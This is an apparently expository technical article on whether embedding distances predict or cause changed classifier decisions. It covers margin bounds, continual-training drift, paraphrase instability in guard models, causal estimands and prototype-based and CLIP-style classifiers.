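where $R = m / \lVert a \rVert$ is the safe radius and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. In this idealised case the distance matters only in proportion to the safe radius, so it can't replace the margin. However large $D$ becomes, the probability stays below one half, because a random displacement is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

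The internal state can also move without affecting the readout at all. The study ran similar edits through two smaller networks whose readout uses only the number of pulses each unit emits in a time window. In 89,176 of 1,297,705 versions for one network and 72,380 for the other, the pulses in the last layer changed their timing but not their counts, so every score stayed exactly the same.

### Kinds of edit

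Averages over many inputs can show a much closer relation. *Same Answer, Different Representations*, from February 2026, edited images in fixed ways and observed the effect on models that answer multiple-choice questions about them. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, with embeddings read at the last token of the prompt:

| Edit | Mean Euclidean distance | Mean cosine | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
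| Shift sideways | 104 | 0.995 | 6.2% |
| Pad or crop | 113 | 0.995 | 6.5% |
| Rescale | 132 | 0.993 | 7.9% |
| Rescale and pad | 145 | 0.992 | 8.0% |
| Rotate by 30 degrees | 262 | 0.976 | 12.2% |
| Overlay text naming an answer | 551 | 0.918 | 19.2% |

Ranking the six kinds of edit by average distance gives the same order as ranking them by how often they changed the answer. For Gemma-3-4B, which the study tested on eight kinds of edit, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.93. Someone choosing between kinds of edit could therefore use the average distance to guess which would change more answers. But the averages combine images whose answer changed with images whose answer didn't, so they can't show whether distance predicts which images' answers change within one kind of edit. The speech classifier's results give reason to think it may not.

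The same study contains the clearest case of large movement without a new answer. Each overlay named an option the model had not chosen, but the model kept its original answer for about 81% of the overlaid images. In embeddings averaged over a freely written answer, the overlay moved images by a mean cosine distance of 0.177, which is 78% of the mean distance between unrelated images (0.228). This average includes images whose answers changed, but even if each of those had moved by 0.228, the rest would have moved by about 0.165 on average. Some of that movement may come from different wording in the written answers.

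A given distance also doesn't mean the same thing in another model. The overlay changed 20.3% of Gemma-3-4B's answers, about as many as in Qwen3-VL-2B, but it moved the same type of embedding by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images.

### Drift during further training

The best correlations come from Wu's experiments on further training. Wu taught a language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. For each of the first six, Wu measured how far the embeddings of the test questions drifted between the end of training on that language and the end of the whole sequence. Wu measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the correct answers over the same period. Wu chose the training method but did not directly control the drift.

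Across six languages and three training methods, drift and forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.85. In a separate run with Llama-3-8B it was 0.71. Drift on general mathematics and code questions did not track forgetting, as the averages for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next show:

| What the training updates | Drift on general questions | Drift on learned languages | Rise in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
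| A memory table looked up by short token sequences | 21% | 39% | 0.305 | −7.3 points |
| One small set of added weights, reused for every language | 68% | 38% | 0.300 | −11.7 points |
| A new set of added weights per language, merged into the model | 50% | 30% | 0.157 | −7.0 points |

Three methods are too few to estimate a correlation for general questions. The memory table is still a clear counterexample, because it drifted least on those questions but its loss on the learned languages rose most.

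Drift on a task's own inputs has a mathematical advantage as a predictor, because it limits how much the loss on those inputs can change, which drift on other inputs does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has length at most $\sqrt{2}$. If the readout matrix $U$ is fixed, moving an input's embedding by $d$ therefore changes the loss on that input by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert U \rVert_2 \lVert d \rVert$, where $\lVert U \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $U$ can stretch a vector. In particular, the model's answer to a question can't change if the question's embedding and $U$ both stay the same.

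Some of the correlation of 0.85 reflects differences between languages, since Navajo had both the most drift and the most forgetting under every method. Comparing methods within each language removes these differences, and the relation that remains is weaker. In Wu's figures, the method with more drift also had more forgetting in 14 of 18 such comparisons for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 13 of 18 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 9 expected by chance.

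Loss can also rise without changing an answer. The memory table and the reused weights had nearly equal drift and nearly equal rises in loss, but the reused weights lost more accuracy. The memory table had learned only 6 of 64 Navajo test words, compared with 23 for the reused weights, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Wu ran the sequence with one order of languages and one random seed, so the differences between methods could change on another run.

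### Noise of a chosen size

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, from March 2026, trained simple toxicity classifiers on language-model embeddings of length one, then kept the classifiers fixed and moved the embeddings of the test comments by controlled amounts. At a magnitude of 0.028, the AUROC for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, or chance. The paper describes perturbations of 2% of the embedding's length as enough to cause near-random performance.

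That description doesn't fit the main type of noise. The formula adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate, and an embedding of length one with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of only $1/\sqrt{896} \approx 0.033$. The total length of the noise is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, or 60% of the embedding's length. The other two types of movement are far smaller at the same stated magnitude:

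| Movement at magnitude 0.02 | Length of the movement | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every coordinate | 0.60 | 31° | 0.86 |
| One random direction, the same for all comments | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.9998 |
| A partial random rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° | 0.9995 |

The experiment with independent noise therefore shows that large random movements ruin these classifiers. But at a magnitude of 0.01, the AUROC fell by less than 5%, even though the noise was still about 30% of the embedding's length.

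The paper reports that all three types of movement brought the AUROC down to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude. This is puzzling for the single shared direction, because adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every toxicity score and leaves the order of the comments unchanged. Rescaling the embeddings to length one afterwards disturbs that order only slightly. Such a shift could change many labels by pushing scores over the threshold, but it should hardly affect the AUROC. The reported drop doesn't follow from the paper's formula, so the code may have done something different. The paper also lists the size of the drift in real model updates as unknown, so it is unclear how often movements like these occur in deployed classifiers.

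### What the original margin already predicts

Among the 84 recordings that the speech classifier originally labeled correctly, the original margin had a rank correlation of −0.57 with the share of versions that made the label wrong. Only 13 recordings had any such version, and 12 of these were among the 21 recordings with the smallest margins. The thirteenth had an ordinary margin and only one such version out of 6,941.

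Margins also predict label changes well when serving conditions differ in small numerical ways, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Text, Different Prediction* sets these conditions and observes the changes in probability, without measuring embedding distances. Let $T$ be half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. As with the bound for score changes, the label cannot change if the original gap between the top two probabilities is more than $2T$. Lower-precision arithmetic usually changes the probabilities little, and the label changes it caused were concentrated at small margins. Rerunning only the low-margin predictions under the original conditions, 22% of requests, caught all 44 label changes in held-out data.

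This method fails when the disturbance is large. Some of the classifiers put padding tokens before the text and number positions from the start of the padding, so adding padding shifts the position of every real token. The extra padding changed about one in five labels in these classifiers, across a wide range of margins.

The original score can contain more information than the margin alone. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's response is safe, on paraphrases of the same responses. They counted a response as unstable if at least one paraphrase changed its label. Depending on the model, 36% to 75% of responses with an original safety score of 0.25 or less were unstable, compared with at most 0.8% of those scoring 0.75 or more. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from the threshold of 0.5, so a baseline using only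 the margin would miss this difference. Several of the percentages are simple fractions, such as 83.33% and 76.92%, which suggests that some groups contained few responses. Pinneri and Louizos didn't measure embedding distances either.

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the data around an embedding help predict a changed label when added to the distance to the boundary. They moved embeddings step by step towards the label with the second-highest score, up to a fixed distance, and recorded whether the label changed. For each starting point, they calculated the approximate distance to the boundary and the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target label, a measure of local data support. On held-out examples, boundary distance predicted label changes much better than the classifier's accuracy or loss, and adding local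 support improved the prediction further.

This test favors boundary distance because the search moves toward the boundary. With one linear readout and two labels, the distance to the boundary completely determines whether the search succeeds. Any gain from local support in those cases must come from pooling several models or from the form of the prediction rule. Ordinary rewordings aren't chosen to move toward the boundary, so the result may not apply to them.

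In another experiment, which applies more directly to embedding distances, Gemou and colleagues trained several readouts on the same fixed embeddings, changing only the random starting weights. The share of successful searches varied substantially between readouts, while accuracy stayed relatively stable. The distances between inputs were the same for every readout, so they could not have predicted which readout's decisions would be easier to change.

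### A fair test of prediction

A fair test asks how much the distance adds to what the original run already reveals. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if edit $j$ changes the label of input $i$, and 0 otherwise. One can fit the model

$$\log \frac{P(C_{ij} = 1)}{P(C_{ij} = 0)} = \alpha + \beta m_i + \gamma \ell_i + \delta D_{ij},$$

where $m_i$ is the original margin, $\ell_i$ marks the original label and $D_{ij}$ is the embedding distance, and then fit it again without the last term. The distance is useful if the full model gives better predictions on new data. Since the random-direction formula depends on $D/R$, it is worth trying the distance divided by the safe radius as well.

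Comparing edits of the same input gives a stricter test. Suppose a short comment on the invented website has a margin of 0.2 and a long one has a margin of 3. Rewordings move the short comment by about 4, mostly along the first coordinate, and the long one by about 1. The short comment often changes label and the long one never does, so distance predicts label changes when the two comments are pooled. Yet the rewordings that changed the short comment's label may have moved it no further than those that didn't. Giving each input its own constant $\alpha_i$ removes the differences between inputs. The margin and the original label then drop out of the model because they are the same for every edit of an input.

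The signed change in margin is more informative than the absolute change, which treats a strengthened decision like a weakened one. The analyst should compute the margin for the label that the classifier originally chose, even after another label overtakes it. If the analyst recalculates it for whichever label now scores highest, the margin can never be negative, so it can't show that the decision changed. The speech study used the margin for the correct label, which works for the 84 recordings that the classifier got right. For the other 16, this margin can rise even when the decision changes.

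The sample must also include edits that didn't change the decision. Analysts who collect only changed decisions will find many large distances, but they won't know whether equally large distances are common when the decision stays the same. In the speech classifier, unchanged decisions outnumbered changed ones by 27 to 1. The sample should also include edits that caused no internal change, but analysts should report the results with and without them.

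Analysts should choose the layer and the distance measure before looking at the outcomes. In the speech classifier, versions whose label changed from correct to wrong moved further than versions of the same recording whose label stayed the same. The size of the difference depended on where it was measured, averaging 0.02 at the first point and 0.18 at the next. If distance were unrelated to the outcome, independent tests of 32 layers at the usual 5% level would still find at least one false association 81% of the time. The risk is lower in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results, but choosing the layer on one set of inputs and testing it on another avoids the problem.

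The held-out data should include new inputs and, if the rule is meant to be general, new kinds of edit. For the larger LLaMA Guard model, Pinneri and Louizos found that 0.25% of the confidently safe responses were unstable under ordinary paraphrases, compared with 6.5% under rewrites in styles such as legalese or pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the figure rose from 0.06% to 18.9%. A rule fitted only to ordinary paraphrases would have badly underestimated the instability under style rewrites.

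All versions of one input should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a rule can succeed by recognising inputs whose labels change easily. Error estimates should also resample whole inputs, as the speech study does. Its two smaller networks had almost the same accuracy, but one changed labels 5.2 times as often as the other on the same edits. Four of the 100 recordings accounted for the entire gap. On the other 96, the network that changed labels more often overall made fewer changes, 2,806 against 3,195.

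## Why does a correlation between distance and changed decisions not show a cause?

An embedding distance can predict changed decisions well, even on new inputs, without causing any of them. As in any observational research, a third factor, such as how heavily someone rewrote the text, can both increase the distance and change the label. Summaries like distance also have a problem of their own. A causal claim implies what would happen if the distance were different, but an embedding can move the same distance in many ways, which can lead to different labels.

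### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, association, concerns whether two quantities vary together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when an experimenter sets one of them. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether the outcome of a single past case would have been different if one thing had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer a question from a higher one.

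Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to research on the internal workings of neural networks. They argue that researchers should state which level a claim belongs to and support it with evidence from that level. In the invented moderation classifier, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the analyst does | Sentence this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Records distances and labels for 200 rewordings | "The label changed in 34% of rewordings with a long distance and 16% of those with a short one." |
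| Intervention | Adds $(0, -2)$ to the final embeddings of a set of flagged comments | "Adding $(0, -2)$ makes the classifier allow some of these comments." |
| Counterfactual | Reruns one reworded comment, now at $(10, -1)$, with its second coordinate put back to 1 | "The classifier would have flagged this rewording if its second coordinate had stayed at 1." |

Only the first sentence is about distance. The other two name a particular movement.

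A distance study includes an experiment, but the experiment doesn't test whether distance affects the label. The researcher chooses the edit, so the study can show that rewording a comment changes its label and moves its embedding. But the researcher doesn't choose the distance, so the relation between distance and label is still only an association. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) describes a similar case. Suppose researchers randomly assign volunteers to drink alcoholic or non-alcoholic beer, then scan their brains during a reaction-time test. The experiment can show that alcohol slows reactions, and the scans may predict each volunteer's reaction time. Even perfect predictions would not reveal which brain regions keep reactions fast, or where a drug should act to counter the alcohol. Embedding distances, like the scans, may predict the outcome without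 showing what causes it.

Counterfactual questions are usually the hardest, because nobody can rerun the past. Joshi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to infer the hidden factors behind the observed case, change one thing, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. In their view, replacing an internal state (patching) performs only the second step. But if a classifier has fixed weights and no randomness, the input and weights determine the whole run, so there are no hidden factors to infer. An analyst can run the same comment again with one state altered. The analyst must still specify the altered state exactly, and "the same comment, but with a distance of 1" doesn't do that.

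### Estimands and identifiability

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could measure it perfectly. Let $C = 1$ if the decision changed, and let $D$ be the distance, either short or long. A distance study estimates

$$P(C = 1 \mid D = \text{long}) - P(C = 1 \mid D = \text{short}),$$

while the claim that distance causes changed decisions is about

$$P(C = 1 \mid do(D = \text{long})) - P(C = 1 \mid do(D = \text{short})).$$

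Pearl's symbol $do$ means that someone sets the distance from outside instead of observing it. The two estimands can differ greatly. Weichwald and Peters give an example with three variables,

$$Z_2 = N_2, \qquad Z_1 = Z_2 + N_1, \qquad Z_3 = Z_1 + 5Z_2 + N_3,$$

where the $N$s are independent noise with a variance of 1. In observed data, $Z_3$ is on average 3.5 higher for each unit of $Z_1$. If an experimenter sets $Z_1$ one unit higher, $Z_3$ rises by only 1. The observed slope is steeper because a high $Z_1$ is a sign of a high $Z_2$, which has its own large effect on $Z_3$. Collecting more data would only make the estimate of 3.5 more precise.

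An estimand is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Suppose the internal state at some layer predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. As Joshi and colleagues note, the state might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both. The prediction is equally accurate in either case, so it doesn't identify the effect of the state.

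Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers often claim from common methods with what the methods can support:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training a simple classifier (a probe) to read a concept from the embedding | The model computes with this concept | The embedding contains information that predicts the concept |
| Splitting embeddings into features with a sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own concepts | A few active features at a time can reconstruct the embeddings |
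| Adding a direction to the internal state (steering) | The model represents the concept by this direction | Adding the direction shifts the output |
| Disabling a group of components | This group is the mechanism | Disabling it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

Their coding rules place correlation analysis, like probes, at the level of association. A correlation between distance and changed decisions therefore justifies saying that distance "predicts" those changes, but not that it "drives" or "explains" them.

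They also ran a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure measures how easily a reader could be misled, not how many findings are wrong. The scoring ignores hedges, and it treats "encodes" as a claim of the highest level, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Excluding gaps that result only from such conventional wording, the share is 47.0%. Language models made most of the classifications, and different models agreed only moderately on the level of a claim.

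### Light and heavy rewrites

Suppose users of the invented website reword 200 flagged comments. Half of the rewrites are light, with a few words replaced, and half are heavy, with whole sentences rewritten.

| Kind of rewrite | Short distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 of 80 changed the decision (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Heavy | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

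In the pooled row, decisions changed more than twice as often when the distance was long, but within each kind of rewrite, distance made no difference. The kind of rewrite is a confounder, a third factor that influences both distance and decisions and so makes them vary together. Heavy rewriting makes both long distances and changed decisions more common. Most of the rewrites with long distances are heavy, so decisions change more often in that group.

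The pooled row is also consistent with a real effect. On another website, a long distance might raise the rate of changed decisions from 16% to 34% among both light and heavy rewrites, and the pooled row would be the same. An analyst who didn't record the kind of rewrite could not tell the two websites apart, so the effect is not identifiable from the pooled data.

An analyst who did record it can adjust for it by calculating the rate within each kind $k$ and weighting it by that kind's share of all rewrites:

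$$P(C = 1 \mid do(D)) = \sum_k P(C = 1 \mid D, k)\, P(k).$$

For both short and long distances, this gives $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 25\%$, so the difference of 18 percentage points disappears. The formula is correct only if the kind of rewrite is the only confounder. Text length could be another, since it can affect both the distance and the margin. The analyst should adjust only for factors that were settled before the embedding moved. Adjusting for the change in margin would hide even a real effect, because the original margin and its change together determine whether the label changes.

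Heavy rewriting, the confounder in this example, can affect the label only through the final embedding, whereas a confounder in a clinical study can affect the patient's health by a route that bypasses the treatment. Heavy rewriting can still change the label without acting through the distance, because the coordinate that accounts for most of the distance need not be the one that changes the label. Both coordinates belong to the same displacement, so it is hard to say what changing the distance alone would mean.

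### What would it mean to change the distance?

An ordinary classifier never computes the distance between two versions of an input. When it runs on a reworded comment at $(10, -1)$, the network does not contain the original comment's embedding. The analyst could compare the rewording with an original at $(10, 1)$, for a distance of 2, or with one at $(10, 5)$, for a distance of 6, and the classifier would allow the rewording in both cases. Only classifiers built to compare embeddings, for example with a class average, compute a distance when they run.

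This objection is not decisive, because a changed decision is also a comparison of two runs, and it is normal to explain one difference by another. For example, a patient's blood pressure may fall because the dose of a drug rose. The full displacement can explain a changed label in the same way, because together with the original embedding it determines the new embedding and therefore the new label. The distance does not determine the displacement, however, and this is the more serious problem.

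Suppose a heavy rewrite moves the comment from $(10, 1)$ to $(4, -1)$, a distance of about 6.3, and the classifier allows it. Whether the classifier would still have allowed it at a distance of 2 depends on how the analyst shortens the movement. If the analyst puts the first coordinate back to 10, the comment lands at $(10, -1)$ and the classifier allows it. If the analyst shrinks the whole displacement in proportion, the comment lands at about $(8.1, 0.37)$ and the classifier flags it.

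Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this problem with the example of cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Their invented numbers are as follows:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
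| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

In an example invented by Spirtes and Scheines, a diet that sets total cholesterol to medium leaves a person with a 10% risk of heart disease if it raises HDL and an 80% risk if it raises LDL. They call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40%, independently, have high LDL. The observed risk at a medium total is therefore 61%, which reflects how the two kinds happen to be mixed in that population. A randomised trial of a single diet wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would produce one definite result and no sign that another diet with the same total would produce a different one. Something similar happened in practice, according to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). Some experiments with diets found that higher total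 cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found that it raised it.

Recent work in statistics and economics extends the argument to other totals, such as years of schooling or calories eaten. In *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026), a total is a weighted sum of components with weights $\alpha_j$, and each unit of component $j$ changes the outcome by $\beta_j$. If an intervention changes component $j$ by $q_j$ for every unit added to the total, then

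$$\text{effect of one unit} = \sum_j \beta_j q_j, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \alpha_j q_j = 1.$$

Suppose two components each have a weight of 1 in a total, and raising them by one unit changes the outcome by 1 and 2, respectively. Raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1 adds one unit to the total and changes the outcome by $2 - 2 = 0$. Lowering the first by 2 and raising the second by 3 also adds one unit to the total, but changes the outcome by $-2 + 6 = 4$. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about a total assumes a distribution over the ways of setting its components, which researchers usually leave unstated.

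A distance is not a weighted sum, but it has the same problem. For the invented comment at $(10, 1)$, the share of movements that change the label depends on how the experimenter chooses their direction:

| Direction of the movement | Distance 0.5 | Distance 2 | Distance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first coordinate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Down the second coordinate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All directions equally likely | 0% | 33% | 46% |

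Each row is a correct answer to the question of how distance affects this comment's label. The question has no single answer unless we specify how to choose directions.

Randomisation doesn't solve this. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) show this for totals in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, where they argue that a total only summarises its components and does not itself cause the outcome. For example, a child who goes from one enrichment activity to two might add music lessons to homework, or give up homework for music lessons and sport. In the second case the total rises although homework falls, so comparing totals can suggest that activities do harm even if every activity helps. In their data on children's skills, some estimates gave at least 30% to 40% of the weight to comparisons like the second, and estimates that excluded them were about twice as large. Comparisons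 of distances have the same weakness. The movement $(-9, 0)$ is longer than $(0, -2)$, but it contains less of the component that changes the label.

The causal claim may also be impossible to refute if nobody has stated how the distance is to be set. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with an invented dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia predicts what Omar will observe if he intervenes on a variable. He tries several actions, and whenever the result differs from her prediction, she replies that he hasn't performed the intervention properly. She accepts his action only when the result matches. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the observed data passes every experiment. Someone defending the causal claim about distance could likewise object that a real rewording would not have moved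 the embedding by $(-9, 0)$. The objection is fair only if the defender specified in advance which movements count.

### When a summary can be a cause

A summary can still be a cause. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, and temperature is accepted as a cause even though countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Spirtes and Scheines describe when a summary can be a cause. They change the numbers in their example so that the risk depends only on total cholesterol: 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium one and 80% at a high one. Every way of reaching a medium total now gives a risk of 30%, so they call the effect *determinate*. The same total can still have an ambiguous effect on another outcome. If HDL alone causes a second disease, the effect of total cholesterol on that disease depends on which kind of cholesterol the diet changes.

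Rubenstein and colleagues give a general version of this condition. A model of summary variables is an *exact transformation* of a detailed model if every intervention on the details corresponds to an intervention on the summaries, and both models then give the same results for the summaries. The correspondence must also preserve which interventions one can add to others. In their linear example, the average of many causes can be treated as a cause of the average outcome if each individual cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. For weighted sums, Tsao and colleagues similarly require each component's effect to be proportional to its weight, so that $\beta_j = \tau \alpha_j$ for a single number $\tau$. They consider this a strong assumption. For years of schooling, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school.

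At a readout with two labels, the summary $a \cdot d$, which is the component of the displacement that enters the margin identity, meets the condition exactly, because all displacements with the same $a \cdot d$ change the gap between the scores by the same amount. Fisher length, $\sqrt{d^\top F d}$, meets it approximately for small displacements if the outcome is the KL divergence, but its effect on the label is ambiguous because it doesn't show whether the margin rose or fell. Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally and ignores the sign of the movement, so it can have a determinate effect on the label only in special cases.

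One such case is a movement shorter than the safe radius, which is 1 for the comment at $(10, 1)$, because no movement that short changes the label. "The label stayed the same because the embedding moved by only 0.5" is therefore a legitimate causal explanation. For the same reason, any label that changed would have stayed the same if the final embedding had moved by less than the safe radius. But because this is true of every changed decision, it can't explain why one rewording changed the label and another, which moved the embedding further, did not.

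Distance can also have a definite effect if all the movements go in the same direction. If an experimenter moves the comment straight down the second coordinate by different amounts, the label changes once the distance exceeds 1. Each distance can be set in only one way, so the claim that distance affects the label is unambiguous. However, the choice of direction provides most of the explanation. The claim also has a definite meaning if the experimenter draws the directions at random, as in the earlier experiment that added noise to the embeddings of toxic comments. But it is then a claim about random noise of a given size, not about rewordings.

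A defender of distance might instead limit the claim to the rewordings that users actually write. This is reasonable, since Rubenstein and colleagues stress that whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions one allows. The limited claim can also be tested. If distance has a determinate effect, the direction in which an embedding moves shouldn't help predict the label among rewordings of the same comment that move it equally far. Tanvir and Zhong came close to this test, though they measured probabilities instead of labels. They found that displacements of nearly equal length can have very different effects.

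Even if distance passed the test on one set of rewordings, the result might not hold for others. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) discusses the claim that today's temperature affects tomorrow's. The temperature at a sensor and the region's average temperature are nearly the same when people only observe them. Heating the air around the sensor changes the temperature there but not the regional average, and it has almost no effect on tomorrow's weather. Similarly, distance might closely track the second coordinate in comments that users reword on their own, but stop tracking it when someone rewrites comments to change only the first coordinate.

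## When is distance itself part of the decision rule?

Some classifiers choose a label by measuring how far an input's embedding lies from stored reference points, such as training examples, class averages or the embeddings of label names. If these distances change enough to make a different label the closest, the decision changes by definition. The distance is therefore part of the computation that produces the decision, but it doesn't show which feature of the input moved the embedding, or whether a person would call the input and the reference point similar.

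### The decision rules

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of labelled training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one:

$$\hat{y} = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert h - h_i \rVert.$$

A class-average classifier stores only the mean embedding $\mu_k$ of each class and picks the class with the smallest $\lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2$. Expanding the square gives

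$$-\lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2 = 2\mu_k \cdot h - \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so this rule is an ordinary readout with label vector $2\mu_k$ and bias $-\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$. The margin identity and the safe radius apply to it unchanged. An input can move far from every class average and keep its label, as long as the same average remains closest.

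Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of an image with stored *prototypes*. To recognise 200 species of bird, it turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each patch, and compares them with ten prototypes per species. The similarity to prototype $p_j$ comes from the closest patch $z$:

$$g_j = \max_z \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

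where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score of species $k$ is a weighted sum, $s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$, and the highest score wins. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. It can therefore display a real patch beside the part of the new photograph that matched it.

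CLIP classifies images without any training examples of the classes. A user writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image's embedding $h$ with each text's embedding $t_k$:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(h, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\cos(h, t_{k'})/\tau)}.$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) points out that this too is a linear readout, with no biases and with inputs and label vectors of length one. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probabilities. In CLIP, $\tau$ was learned during training and ended at 1/100.

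The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, where the program accepts a pair if $\cos(h, h') \geq \theta$ and rejects it otherwise. The meaning checks that accepted reversed instructions in Frias's audit worked this way. The other rules compare distances with each other, but a threshold rule compares one cosine with a constant, so the cosine's actual value matters.

### A CLIP-style example

Suppose the invented website also screens photographs with a CLIP-style classifier that uses the labels "an advertisement" and "a personal photo" and a temperature of 0.01. A user uploads three versions of one picture.

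| Version | Cosine with "an advertisement" | Cosine with "a personal photo" | Score gap | Probability of "an advertisement" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.88 | advertisement |
| Cropped | 0.25 | 0.265 | $-1.5$ | 0.18 | personal photo |
| Darkened | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.95 | advertisement |

Darkening the picture reduced its similarity to "an advertisement" by 0.06 but made the classifier more confident in that label, because the picture's similarity to the rival label fell further. Cropping reduced the similarity to "an advertisement" by only 0.01 but changed the decision. With a temperature of 1, the original picture's probability for "an advertisement" would be 0.505 instead of 0.88, and all three decisions would be unchanged.

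The two cosines fully explain the new decision. The gap fell by 3.5: 1 from the lower similarity to "an advertisement" and 2.5 from the higher similarity to "a personal photo". Restoring both cosines by any method would bring back the original decision, because the classifier uses nothing else. By contrast, setting the distance between two versions of an input would be ambiguous, and this rule never computes that distance.

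The same decomposition works for prototype networks. When ProtoPNet's prediction changes from $\hat{y}$ to $k$, prototype $j$ contributes $(w_{\hat{y}j} - w_{kj})\,\Delta g_j$ to the change in the gap between the two classes' scores, and these contributions sum exactly to that change. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that the network uses its explanations during classification.

People can also change the stored vectors. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) describes a classifier with one prototype for each of five household objects. The classifier can turn a prototype back into a picture, so a user could choose a replacement from several blends of an old prototype and a new photograph. The classifier then used the new prototype to make its decisions and classified all but one of the validation images correctly.

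None of this shows why a similarity changed. Cropping the advertisement might have removed a logo, a price or a plain background. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, lists this among the open problems. A match between a patch and a prototype doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture produced it.

### Similar to the network, but not to a person

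Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet's similarities agree with human ones. In their first experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to notice to photographs of birds, trying to make a prototype match the wrong part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach. This worked for at least one of a photograph's five most similar prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

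In the examples shown, the network still classified the species correctly. This is possible because the final layer receives only the highest similarity for each prototype, not its location. The displayed match can move from head to stomach without affecting the score, so the explanation includes a location that the last step of the decision doesn't use.

Their second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species to low quality, as might happen if the images came from different sources. Three networks had accuracies of 80% to 82% on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have dropped by roughly 60 to 70 percentage points. The networks had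 learned to rely on compression artefacts, but their explanations showed patches of birds. This result is the more worrying of the two, because a user who looked at the matching patches would have no reason to suspect the file format.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the problem. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the first experiment's success rate to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Compressing random training images from all species lowered accuracy by less than 2 points compared with ordinary training and made the similarities steadier, but didn't eliminate the problem.

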